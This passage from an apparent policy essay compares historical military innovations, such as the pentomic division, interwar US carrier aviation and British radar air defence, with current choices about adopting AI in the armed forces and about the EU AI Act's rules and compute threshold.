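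Plummer says the pentomic change took nearly a decade and left the army less ready for real missions throughout. That figure seems to run from the first studies to the last conversion, since the divisions themselves existed for only about six years. They never fought a war, so nobody knows how badly they would have done. The army found the control problems in peacetime exercises.

The army's mistake was to build itself entirely around a division that made sense only in a nuclear war. If another war like Korea had broken out in 1958, the army would have had no other kind of infantry division to send. Taking nuclear war seriously was not itself a mistake, because it was government policy in 1956.

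### Future Combat Systems

In the early 2000s the US Army began to redesign itself around Future Combat Systems, a family of light vehicles, drones and robots linked by a computer network. The army expected the network to show crews where the enemy was before he could shoot, so their vehicles would need less armour and be easier to move by air. Roadside bombs in Iraq undermined the case for lighter armour, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the programme in 2009. According to Plummer, the technology never matured and the failure cost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer also says some people think the army still lacks an idea to replace it.

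The army kept its heavy tanks and armoured infantry vehicles while it developed the new ones. The programme failed, and the army lost money and years of work, but it still had tanks to fight with in Iraq. If it had scrapped the old vehicles first, the technical failure could have been a disaster.

### Why novelty appeals

Tuck borrows another explanation for these bets from the historian David Edgerton. Edgerton thinks people give new inventions too much credit for change and then divide the past into a series of revolutions. Soldiers who think this way see a surprising victory as an innovative army beating a conservative one. They then assume that the army making the most changes must be the best.

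Tuck's examples show that old weapons can remain useful. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, said nobody used tanks any more, and a year later Ukraine was asking Western countries for them. Ukrainian soldiers have also used an old Maxim machine gun on iron wheels and found that it worked very well against massed attacks. Like Citino, Tuck warns against preparing for one detailed picture of future war.

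Tuck's argument for stability is weaker. He cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that people who got better results made fewer changes, asked more "why" questions and tested their ideas more carefully. But Dörner's volunteers were running imaginary communities in computer simulations, and those who understood the problem may have needed fewer changes. If so, telling an army to change less would not make it wiser. Tuck does not want armies to stand still, and he quotes the political scientist Barry Posen, who says that neither innovation nor stability is good in itself.

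### The cost of waiting

Refusing to bet on a weapon can also get soldiers killed. In February 2005, marines in Iraq urgently asked for more than a thousand trucks built to survive mines. Roadside bombs were killing more Americans than anything else, but the Pentagon began buying such vehicles in large numbers only in 2007, after Gates insisted. By his account, many officials resisted because the trucks did not fit their plans for future wars. People died because of the delay, even though the design was already proven and buying the trucks was hardly a gamble.

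Speakers interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Reimagining the Way the U.S. Prepares for Future Wars* accept some caution but object to "chronic" risk aversion, and one says China is racing ahead without such aversion. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made a similar case when he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that soldiers are better equipped when they fight. This is sensible if the failures show up before the weapon reaches a unit, but soldiers bear the acquisition risk as well if the failures show up afterwards.

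The army in the invented example could also run a trial. Suppose it uses 1 of its 10 units of strength to test the new weapon for a few years, leaving 9, and reorganises only if the trial succeeds. It then has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 14 and a 70 per cent chance of going back to 10, an average of 11.2. That is better than either keeping the old army or committing all of it to the new weapon at once. But the calculation assumes that the trial's result is correct and that war does not come first. It also assumes that the army has 1 unit to spare, which is hardest for overstretched armies, even though they have the most to gain from a trial.

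In 2020 the US Marine Corps decided that it could not wait, and began giving up all its tanks and much of its cannon artillery to pay for missiles and drones, mainly to prepare for a possible war against China. This is close to the kind of trade Kuo warns about, though the marines may be able to borrow tanks from the army, which kept its own. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, discusses the marines' experience while arguing that older forces will stay vital until their replacements are in service, and that they also have to deter enemies and reassure allies in the meantime.

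### Whether to reorganise around AI

Morgan Plummer, a former Pentagon official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies this history to AI. He is happy for the armed forces to use AI in existing units for intelligence, logistics, training and administration, but he objects to building new formations and doctrine around it until it has proved reliable and decisive in combat. He also wants Congress to pay for modern computer systems, and he wants an independent team to try to break any AI system before it helps select or attack targets.

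Some of his evidence will date quickly. He mentions a test in which marines got past an autonomous system's sensors by hiding in a cardboard box, but it took place years before he wrote, and developers have greatly improved their systems since. He is more persuasive about why success in business may not carry over to war. Companies usually have good data and constant access to large computers, and nobody is trying to deceive their sensors. When their systems fail, they mostly lose time or money.

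The 2026 war with Iran supports his distinction. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The United States got this large increase in speed with its existing headquarters, aircraft and missiles, and did not need a new kind of division. The number of targets does not measure how many were correct or worth hitting.

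In January 2026 the Pentagon set up a board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into law. It also required the armed forces to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry say many of the barriers it removed were long overdue to go, but that nobody built enough new capacity to replace what the old rules did, however slowly. A conventional weapon stays much the same after its tests, but developers keep changing AI models, so someone has to keep testing them. In May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier to eight on its most secret networks without a matching increase in evaluators or lawyers. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but did not make any office responsible for ensuring it or provide money for the work.

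They support this with a test, HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models soldiers use now. But such a wide range is a good reason to test each model on the jobs it will do. Kane and Chaudhry also expect that operators will stop using a model if nobody can tell them when it fails, so hurried testing could slow adoption.

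Kuo's theory predicts that an overstretched force will cut proven weapons to pay for new ones. US forces may well be overstretched. AEI's *US Defense Policy and Strategic Guidance for a Multi-Theater Military* says American ambitions in Europe, Asia and the Middle East exceed what the armed forces can support, though AEI is arguing for a larger budget and so has a reason to stress the gap. The Pentagon's clearest cut, though, has been to its ability to find out whether new weapons work. In February 2026, after the staff cuts of 2025, its independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the fast routes for buying weapons, according to Military Times. The congressional auditors who reported this found a higher risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s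 ambitions* that, by the same month, the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

People who want to move faster think the greater danger is being late. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) says that the future of warfare is already visible in Ukraine and that American procurement is still too heavily invested in current weapons. *US Defense Innovation and Industrial Policy* quotes General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, as saying in 2023 that the window for keeping a lasting military advantage was closing.

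Their case is strongest when we consider how long an army takes to reorganise. The army needed about three years to convert its divisions to the ROAD design, which used familiar weapons, and training officers in a new way of fighting would take longer. AI could improve enormously in that time. If an army waits for proof that AI is decisive in combat, it may get that proof by fighting an enemy that has already reorganised. Plummer's standard would be very hard to meet in peacetime, because no test can show that a weapon is decisive in war.

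But rapid progress is also a reason not to build an army around current systems. A formation designed for the models of 2026 may not suit those of 2030, much as the pentomic division did not suit Vietnam. The safest early investments are ones that will be useful however AI develops, such as better data and networks, trained evaluators, and experimental units whose officers learn what the systems can do. Both sides could accept most of this. Kristen Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants "radical transformation" rather than gradual change, but in MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Pushes ‘Radical Transformation’ to Deliver Technology to Warfighters* she makes nearly the same complaint about outdated mainframe computers as Plummer does.

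They would still disagree about when to disband existing units. A reasonable rule is to keep a unit until its replacement has done the same job in exercises against an opponent who is allowed to win. This is a lower standard than proof in combat, and exercises can mislead, but it would have exposed the pentomic division's problems before the whole army converted. Drawing on the history of American military technology, a Hoover Institution chapter similarly recommends adapting older forces while pursuing new technology, and says the Pentagon does not have to gamble everything.

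*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* suggests that the Pentagon invest in phases, with independent reviews, and let local units experiment and adapt quickly. The reviewers would need to understand the technology and not answer to the office buying it, so the Pentagon would have to rehire many of the testers it has let go.

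## How some institutions anticipated correctly

Between the wars the US Navy learned how to use aircraft carriers while keeping the battleships that carriers might replace. In the same years Britain built an air-defence system that held off the German air force in 1940. Both started with crude equipment and made serious mistakes, but they found many of them before the fighting began.

### War games at Newport

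William Sims, who had fought the Bureau of Ordnance over gunnery as a young officer, became president of the Naval War College at Newport after the First World War. He adapted its war games, in which officers commanded miniature fleets, to test new ideas about war at sea. According to Murray, players could use aircraft fairly freely, as long as they stayed within what experienced pilots said was possible. The navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921 to buy aircraft and train pilots, helped the college keep its numbers realistic.

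In a war game late in 1923, the American side had five imaginary carriers and the enemy had four. The real US Navy had one, the *Langley*, a converted coal ship that was still experimental. The American players launched 200 aircraft at once and damaged the enemy's carriers and a battleship.

Games like this showed that carriers fight differently from battleships. A battleship fires steadily and can switch from one target to the next. A carrier launches a group of aircraft, then must wait for them to return, refuel and rearm, so its attacks come in pulses. The damage each pulse does depends on how many aircraft are in it.

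The number of aircraft each carrier can launch can determine whether the enemy is able to strike back. Suppose two fleets have two carriers each, and it takes 12 aircraft to disable a carrier. If each carrier can launch 6, the fleet that strikes first disables one enemy carrier, and the remaining one can strike back. If each can launch 12, the first strike disables both, and neither can strike back. The players concluded that a fleet should find the enemy's carriers first and attack them with as many aircraft as possible.

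### Reeves and the *Langley*

Joseph Reeves, an expert in battleship gunnery, studied at Newport in 1923 and then ran its tactics department. In October 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft. According to *Midway* (Wildenberg, 2005), he was surprised to learn that the *Langley* had never had more than six planes in the air at once. Its crew followed British practice, taking each plane down to the hangar before the next one landed. This kept the deck clear, but it was slow, and the ship could operate only as many planes as the hangar could hold.

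Reeves pressed the crew to find faster methods. They began to park aircraft on the flight deck and put up a barrier to stop landing aircraft from hitting the parked ones. In June 1926 the Bureau of Aeronautics reported that the barrier worked, according to HistoryCentral. The crew also formed specialised teams in coloured jerseys and learned to refuel and rearm aircraft more quickly.

| Date | Aircraft | What the figure counts |
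|---|---|---|
| Late 1925 | 6 | In the air at once |
| February 1926 | 16 | In the air at once |
| Early 1927 | 22 | In the air at once |
| April 1928 | 42 | On board, with 36 of them on the flight deck |

These are Wildenberg's figures. Murray gives a much faster rise, from 14 to 48 in one year. Wildenberg cites the ship's log and a letter from 1928, so his slower version is probably more accurate.

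Reeves also had to convince the rest of the fleet. Each year the fleet held large exercises, called fleet problems, in which two sides fought a mock campaign. In the March 1925 exercise the *Langley* only scouted, but its performance led the fleet's commander to ask for faster work on two much larger carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, according to HistoryCentral. According to a U.S. Navy history, commanders still used the *Langley* mostly for defence, and Reeves set out to prove them wrong in the 1926 exercise.

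In a January 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left its own fleet, launched 83 aircraft against the Panama Canal and surprised the defenders. Instructors from the Naval War College often umpired these exercises and used the results in the college's next war games. During the 1930s the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* fought repeated mock duels, and the ship that struck first kept winning. The navy therefore developed the scout bomber, which no other navy had, to search for an enemy carrier and dive-bomb it as soon as it found one.

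The Americans were also lucky. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships but let the United States turn two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Wildenberg adds that the British had stopped sharing their designs by then, which probably kept the Americans from copying the bad idea of stacking two flight decks on one carrier. Japan built its first large carriers with several flight decks and had to rebuild them in the 1930s.

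### Why the Royal Navy fell behind

The Royal Navy invented the carrier and was well ahead of everyone else in 1918. That April the government merged the navy's air service with the army's to create the Royal Air Force. For most of the next twenty years, the RAF controlled the navy's aircraft and the money for them, while the navy ran the ships and supplied some of the airmen. The navy regained full control only in 1939.

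*Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) traces the damage to British carrier aviation first to the Royal Navy's loss of experienced officers. Those who had experimented with carrier attacks moved to the RAF, where promotion depended on believing in strategic bombing. The navy thus lost the men who might have become its own Sims or Reeves. The RAF also opposed putting more aircraft on carriers because it had to supply them from a limited budget.

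The navy had other problems besides shared control. It could not afford to replace its early carriers, and in trials the *Eagle* could keep only six aircraft up at once. It had learned in the First World War to use aircraft mainly to find the enemy fleet and correct the aim of its own guns. It also expected to fight in the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based aircraft, so it later gave its carriers armoured decks. These made the ships harder to sink but left room for fewer aircraft.

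British naval airmen could still do a great deal with old-fashioned aircraft. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto.

### What the US Navy still had wrong in 1941

The US Navy had seven carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but still expected battleships to decide the war. In 1932 its carriers had made a successful mock attack on Pearl Harbor. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) says the official reports on such exercises focused on operational shortcomings and played down what the results meant for strategy. In 1939 Ernest King, an admiral and a qualified pilot, warned against using carriers for sustained attacks.

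Some of this caution was reasonable. In the 1920s carrier aircraft could not carry bombs big enough to sink a battleship, and flying low to drop a torpedo was close to suicidal. But van Tol finds no record that in the 1930s the college studied how to use several carriers together, although Reeves commanded the whole fleet for part of that decade. The navy had too few carriers to practise with, but the college could have used imaginary ones in its games, as it did in 1923, when the players had five.

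Japan had made more progress here. In April 1941 it put its carriers into a single force, which attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

The Battle of Midway in June 1942 shows the achievements and limits of American preparation. American carriers parked aircraft on deck, so they usually carried 72, half of them scout bombers, compared with 63 aircraft on a Japanese carrier. American dive-bombers set three Japanese carriers on fire within minutes. Wildenberg argues that the battle would have gone very differently without the *Enterprise*'s scouting squadron.

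But with a crowded deck, a carrier had to launch its whole strike together. In exercises the targets were close, so the first aircraft could circle while the others took off. At Midway the targets were much further away. The squadrons lost one another, and the Japanese shot down nearly all the torpedo aircraft, which had little fighter protection. The *Hornet*'s dive-bombers never found the enemy. American codebreakers had also told the fleet where to wait, and the successful dive-bombers arrived together by chance.

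Murray rates the prewar exercises more highly than Jones does. Jones is right that the exercises left the navy without a doctrine for several carriers fighting together. But they had also given it trained crews, fast deck work and an excellent dive-bomber, all of which would have taken years to develop after Pearl Harbor.

### Air defence before radar

Britain had air defences before it had radar. German airships and bombers attacked London during the First World War, and in 1917 the army put Major General Edward Ashmore in charge of defending the city. He connected observers, guns, searchlights and airfields by telephone to a central control room, where staff moved counters across a large map. The full system wasn't ready until September 1918, after the last raid.

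The government dismantled most of it after the war. In 1924 Ashmore tested a smaller version in Kent and Sussex, and the test led to the creation of the volunteer Observer Corps the next year. At the time, planners considered France the likely enemy in the air.

Observers could report an aircraft only once it was nearly overhead. The army also built concrete sound mirrors on the coast, which could pick up an engine perhaps 15 miles away in good conditions. That gave four and a half minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour. A fighter needed longer than that to climb to the bomber's height. The RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air constantly, and it didn't have nearly enough of them.

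### The trials of 1935–1937

Early in 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee on air defence under Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College London. The ministry had asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist, whether a "death ray" could disable aircraft. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it would need far too much power, but that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of RAF research, wanted a demonstration before he paid for more work, so on 26 February Watson-Watt and Wilkins tested the idea near a BBC transmitter at Daventry. They detected a bomber about eight miles away. By the end of the year the detection range was about 60 miles, which gave 18 minutes' warning of the same bomber.

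Early warning of a raid would be of limited use if fighters couldn't find the bombers, so in 1936 and 1937 the RAF worked on how to guide them, without waiting for the radar stations. In trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, some aircraft played the part of enemy bombers. Ground staff received the bombers' positions at intervals, as they later would from radar, and guided fighters towards them by radio.

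Calculating an interception course took too long, so Tizard suggested a shortcut. Suppose a bomber is 40 miles from a fighter, and its course makes an angle of 40 degrees with the line between them. The controller sends the fighter off at 40 degrees to the same line, on the same side. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so if the aircraft fly at the same speed, they meet where the courses cross, after about 26 miles each. A faster fighter gets there first. When the bomber turned, the controller drew a new line and judged the angle again. With practice, controllers made most of their interceptions this way.

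The radar station at Bawdsey in Suffolk performed badly in an exercise in September 1936. The scientists and the RAF treated the result as a fault to correct, and in 1937 three stations did well enough for the government to approve a chain of 20. The British tested radar much more rigorously before relying on it than the US Navy had tested its torpedo exploder.

### How the parts worked together

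Dowding took over the new Fighter Command in July 1936. He combined radar with the telephones, observers and map tables that Ashmore had used.

| Part | What it did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal radar | Detected aircraft over the sea and measured their distance | Gave poor estimates of height, direction and numbers, and could not see inland |
| Filter room | Compared reports from neighbouring stations and merged them into one track | Took time, and could confuse two raids |
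| Observer Corps | Followed aircraft by eye and ear after they crossed the coast | Struggled in cloud and darkness |
| Group and sector control rooms | Chose which squadrons to send, then steered them by radio | Depended on telephone lines and exposed buildings |
| Fighters | Attacked the raid, and sent out a regular radio signal so that the ground could plot them | Had limited fuel, and needed time to climb |

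The filter room was important because the position from a single radar station could be misleading. If one station measured a raid as 50 miles away and its neighbour measured it as 60, the staff could draw an arc around each station at the measured distance and see where the arcs crossed. This gave a better position than relying on either station's estimate of direction. With a reliable track, squadrons could wait on the ground until a raid was coming, which saved fuel and let pilots rest.

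The system also needed enough fighters. The Strategy Bridge reports that Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence from March 1936, bought more of them than the RAF asked for. He wanted Britain to survive an opening "knock-out blow" and then wear Germany down with the help of sea power. Fighters were also cheaper than bombers.

British planners still got a good deal wrong. They expected bombers to fly from Germany without escorts, but after June 1940 the Germans flew from France with fighter escorts. British pilots had practised tight formations suited to attacking unescorted bombers, and had to loosen them during the battle. At night, controllers usually could not guide a fighter close enough for its pilot to see the enemy. From September 1940 the Germans bombed London for 57 nights in a row and lost few aircraft.

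The Royal Navy used the same idea at sea, directing its fighters by radar against Italian air attacks. Although the Americans had led in carrier aviation for a decade, they learned this method from the British. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes how American observers on British carriers reported it home, and how the US Navy tested it on the *Yorktown* in the summer of 1941.

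### Civilians, admirals or rivals

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces like routine and independence, so they seldom change much by themselves. In his account, major change should come when a foreign threat grows and civilians step in. Because civilians lack technical knowledge, they seek help from officers with unconventional views.

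British rearmament fits this theory well. Inskip overruled the air force's preference for bombers, and Dowding believed in fighters when many of his colleagues did not. But the control rooms and the Observer Corps existed years before Hitler came to power, the Air Ministry's own scientists proposed Tizard's committee, and Dowding was already a senior officer. The civilians mostly sped up and paid for work that others had begun. The theory fits American carriers less well, because the United States faced no urgent threat in the 1920s.

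Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, gives senior officers most of the credit in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thinks peacetime innovation succeeds when respected commanders form a new idea of how to win and then create a promotion path for younger officers who specialise in it. Change should therefore take about as long as those officers take to reach senior rank.

Rosen's theory fits the US Navy's adoption of carriers well. Rear Admiral William Moffett, an officer from the battleship navy, ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. He could protect people like Reeves and help younger airmen advance. But Congress created an important part of the promotion path with a 1926 law that reserved carrier commands for qualified aviators and observers. The theory fits British air defence less well. Fighter pilots already had careers in the RAF, and the Battle of Britain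 came less than six years after the first radar experiment, much too soon for a new generation of officers to have risen through the ranks.

Other scholars emphasise competition between services. The American airman Billy Mitchell wanted a separate air force to control military aviation, and his campaign pushed the navy to prove what carriers could do. The US Marine Corps studied landings on defended coasts partly because it needed a role that would justify its existence. In Britain, though, competition between the navy and the air force slowed the development of carriers. Competition seems to help only if each service can run its own experiments.

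Cultural theories start from what members of a service believe and take for granted. Van Tol contrasts the US Navy's habit of experiment at Newport with the more hierarchical Royal Navy, where admirals had presumably been promoted for knowing the answers. That difference probably mattered, but the US Navy also barely tested its torpedoes, and an air force devoted to bombing built the best air defence in the world. So the habits of a particular office may matter more than the culture of a whole service.

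The newest group of theories concerns change from below, which scholars have studied much less. During the Spanish Civil War, German crews used their 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns against tanks. A German army review rejected the gun for that purpose in 1937, but the gun destroyed many of the British tanks lost in Operation Battleaxe in 1941. The *Langley*'s crew also found many of their own solutions, though Reeves had told them to look. Soldiers and sailors are often the first to see what works, but they need a senior officer to spread it.

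I think Rosen explains the carriers best, and Posen explains why Britain rearmed so quickly once it felt threatened.

In both cases, people repeatedly tested their ideas against realistic figures, and someone with authority acted on the results. Neither theory includes this. Two successes can't prove that this was the cause, but the comparison with the Royal Navy gives it some support, because the Royal Navy had the same technology and much less freedom to experiment.

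### Winning with a wrong forecast

The Strategy Bridge quotes Posen's finding that in each battle in western Europe in 1940, the side that had prepared for it won. Those battles were short, but in a longer war, a force that loses at first because its forecast was wrong can still have time to correct it. As Michael Howard argued, the ability to correct a forecast quickly matters more than the forecast itself.

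By the end of October 1942, the US Navy had lost four large carriers. In the battle off the Santa Cruz Islands that month, its carriers had no standard formation, and the officers directing their fighters were unreliable. The captain of the *Enterprise* reported that the navy urgently needed "a sound doctrine". Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted rules for several carriers sailing close together. Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, asked the fleet for comments and encouraged experiments.

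A new doctrine in mid-1943 let carriers move between groups without special retraining. Ships also gained combat information centres, where crews combined radar and radio reports. An officer on a destroyer near Guadalcanal developed the version for surface ships, and Hone and colleagues write that combat veterans were soon teaching it in schools close to the fighting. By 1944 the carriers could keep a continuous flow of aircraft over a target, rather than attacking in single pulses as in the Newport games.

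Jones warns against making this learning sound too smooth. Much of it came at first from memos by individual officers, and the navy's bulletins on the battles of August to October 1942 appeared only in March 1943. The Americans could tolerate the delay because an ocean separated them from Japan and their shipyards completed 17 large carriers, 8 light ones and 77 small escort carriers by the end of the war. Congress had authorised many of the large carriers in 1940, so even rapid adaptation depended on decisions made before the United States entered the war.

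The faster a force corrects its methods, the smaller the reserves it needs. Suppose a force loses 15 per cent of its remaining strength each month until it corrects its methods. It would have 52 per cent of its original strength left after four months, but only 14 per cent after a year. A force that takes a year can continue only if it has large reserves or can quickly build new ones.

In early June 1940 the French army changed its methods on the Somme, holding villages and woods as strongpoints that were meant to fight on even when surrounded. The Germans suffered heavy losses for a few days. But France had already lost many of its best divisions in Belgium and had almost no reserves behind the new line, which soon broke.

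A military's reserves include people who can train others. Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots than the United States, but it trained too few replacements. As the veterans died, much of what they had learned was lost.

Commanders also need honest reports, or they will correct the wrong thing. In October 1944 Japanese airmen claimed to have sunk 11 American carriers off Formosa, now Taiwan, but they had sunk no ships. The Japanese army believed the claim and sent troops to fight a major battle on Leyte, in the Philippines, where the undamaged carriers helped cut off the troops' supplies.

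## Where AI rules and tests were built for earlier systems

An armed force with a wrong forecast can still do well if it finds the mistake early enough to correct it. The same is true of people who regulate or test AI. A rule from 2021 or 2023 reflects the AI systems of that year, so parts of it will be out of date by 2026. The damage depends on how long the outdated parts stay in use and what goes wrong in the meantime.

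### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It borrowed its method from product-safety law and sorted AI systems by their use. A system for screening job applicants would face strict requirements because a bad one could do a lot of harm, while a spam filter would face hardly any.

This method does not suit a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into thousands of products. A dangerous fault in the model could appear in all of those products at once, and the companies selling them cannot easily repair a model they did not train.

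According to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in the EU's rules in August 2021. He is answering critics who often say that ChatGPT took lawmakers by surprise in November 2022. Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the rules he is defending, but other sources support his dates. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also traces the first calls for such rules to August 2021, and Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* dates the first draft provisions to late that year.

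| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no rules for general-purpose models. |
| August 2021 | Outside groups point out the gap in a public consultation. |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, then chairing the council of national governments, suggests treating these models separately. |
| Late 2022 | The governments agree that providers of general-purpose AI should have some duties. ChatGPT appears at about the same time. |
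| June 2023 | The European Parliament proposes several layers of rules for these models. |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a final text, which they formally adopt in 2024. |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties. |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on sale before August 2025 must comply. |

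The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to notice a change from failures to act on it. People warned of the gap in the AI Act within four months. Lawmakers took another 28 months to agree on a remedy, and the Commission could not enforce it until almost five years after the warning. ChatGPT made the problem too prominent to put off. When the negotiations ended, the European Commission (2023) acknowledged that its approach had evolved with the technology.

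The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model and tell the companies building on it what it can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models must test them for dangerous weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which the Commission can update without changing the law.

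The people who knew most about the new models had a lot to lose, like the cavalry officers whom armies consulted about tanks. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says technology companies had unusually good access to senior officials during 2023 and had largely succeeded in keeping requirements for these models out of the law. That verdict was too pessimistic, because the final agreement, reached a few weeks after publication, included binding duties. But the companies may still have weakened those duties.

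### Enforcement and delay

The Commission can now order changes to a model, restrict its sale, or fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a few days before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The whole AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, employs more than 125 people.

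The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security and outside testing, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

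In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Act could keep up with the technology because it covers the whole life of a model, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers say about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. With 36 evaluators, the EU could probably check only a few companies thoroughly.

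The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were the core of the 2021 proposal and were due to apply from August 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had found that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet named the authorities to enforce the rules.

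The new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. But the delay will have lasting effects, because the rules generally won't apply to a high-risk system that is already on sale when they begin, unless its maker changes the design significantly. A company that sells hiring software in 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without following the rules.

The rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act took effect on time even though lawmakers added them late and in a hurry, while the rules that the Commission had planned from the start were delayed. A shortage of standards and officials explains the delay better than a failure to foresee ChatGPT.

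The amendment also shows that the EU can change a law in just eight months, though governments and companies usually agree to a postponement more readily than to new duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due. Parliament had approved the text on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A simple ban needs much less preparation than a set of technical standards for hiring software.

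The delay to the EU's rules for high-risk AI resembles a problem the British Army had between the wars. In its manuals, the army told its different arms to work together, but it held few large exercises where they could practise. The EU likewise wrote its requirements before it had the standards and authorities to apply them. The comparison is useful here because it directs attention to staff and standards rather than to the wording of the law.

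The 2021 proposal itself looks more like preparing for the last war, since it regulated AI much as the EU already regulated lifts and toys. But outsiders objected early and lawmakers listened, so the Act's treatment of general-purpose models is mostly a successful correction. They were also lucky to still be negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, because if they had finished in 2022, they would have had to reopen the law.

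### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The negotiators of 2023 also had to decide which general-purpose models needed the strictest rules. They chose a compute threshold, based on how much computation a model's training used. Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Going by a comparison in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an ordinary laptop would need about 300,000 years to do that many.

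Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, explain how to estimate the number. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

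6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple formula is accurate enough for most purposes.

Training compute was a reasonable measure to choose in 2023. Models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Outsiders can check the estimate against the size of the data centre without seeing the company's secrets. The rule also mainly affects companies that can afford to comply, because large training runs are expensive. Erben and colleagues looked at other measures and found none that did all of this as well.

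### Why the threshold is weakening

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold will miss some models that would have needed enough computation to exceed it a few years earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

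Developers have also changed how they divide computation between the stages of training. They first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it on particular skills. Until about 2024, pre-training typically used a hundred times as much computation as post-training. Then new post-training methods, which teach a model to reason through a problem in steps, began to improve models much more for the same amount of computation.

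Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. The institute estimates that the new methods can cut pre-training computation about tenfold for the same performance. Suppose a company had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model the old way, with a hundredth as much post-training as pre-training. If it cut pre-training tenfold and kept post-training the same, it would need about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the threshold, so a model of the same ability would no longer trigger the presumption.

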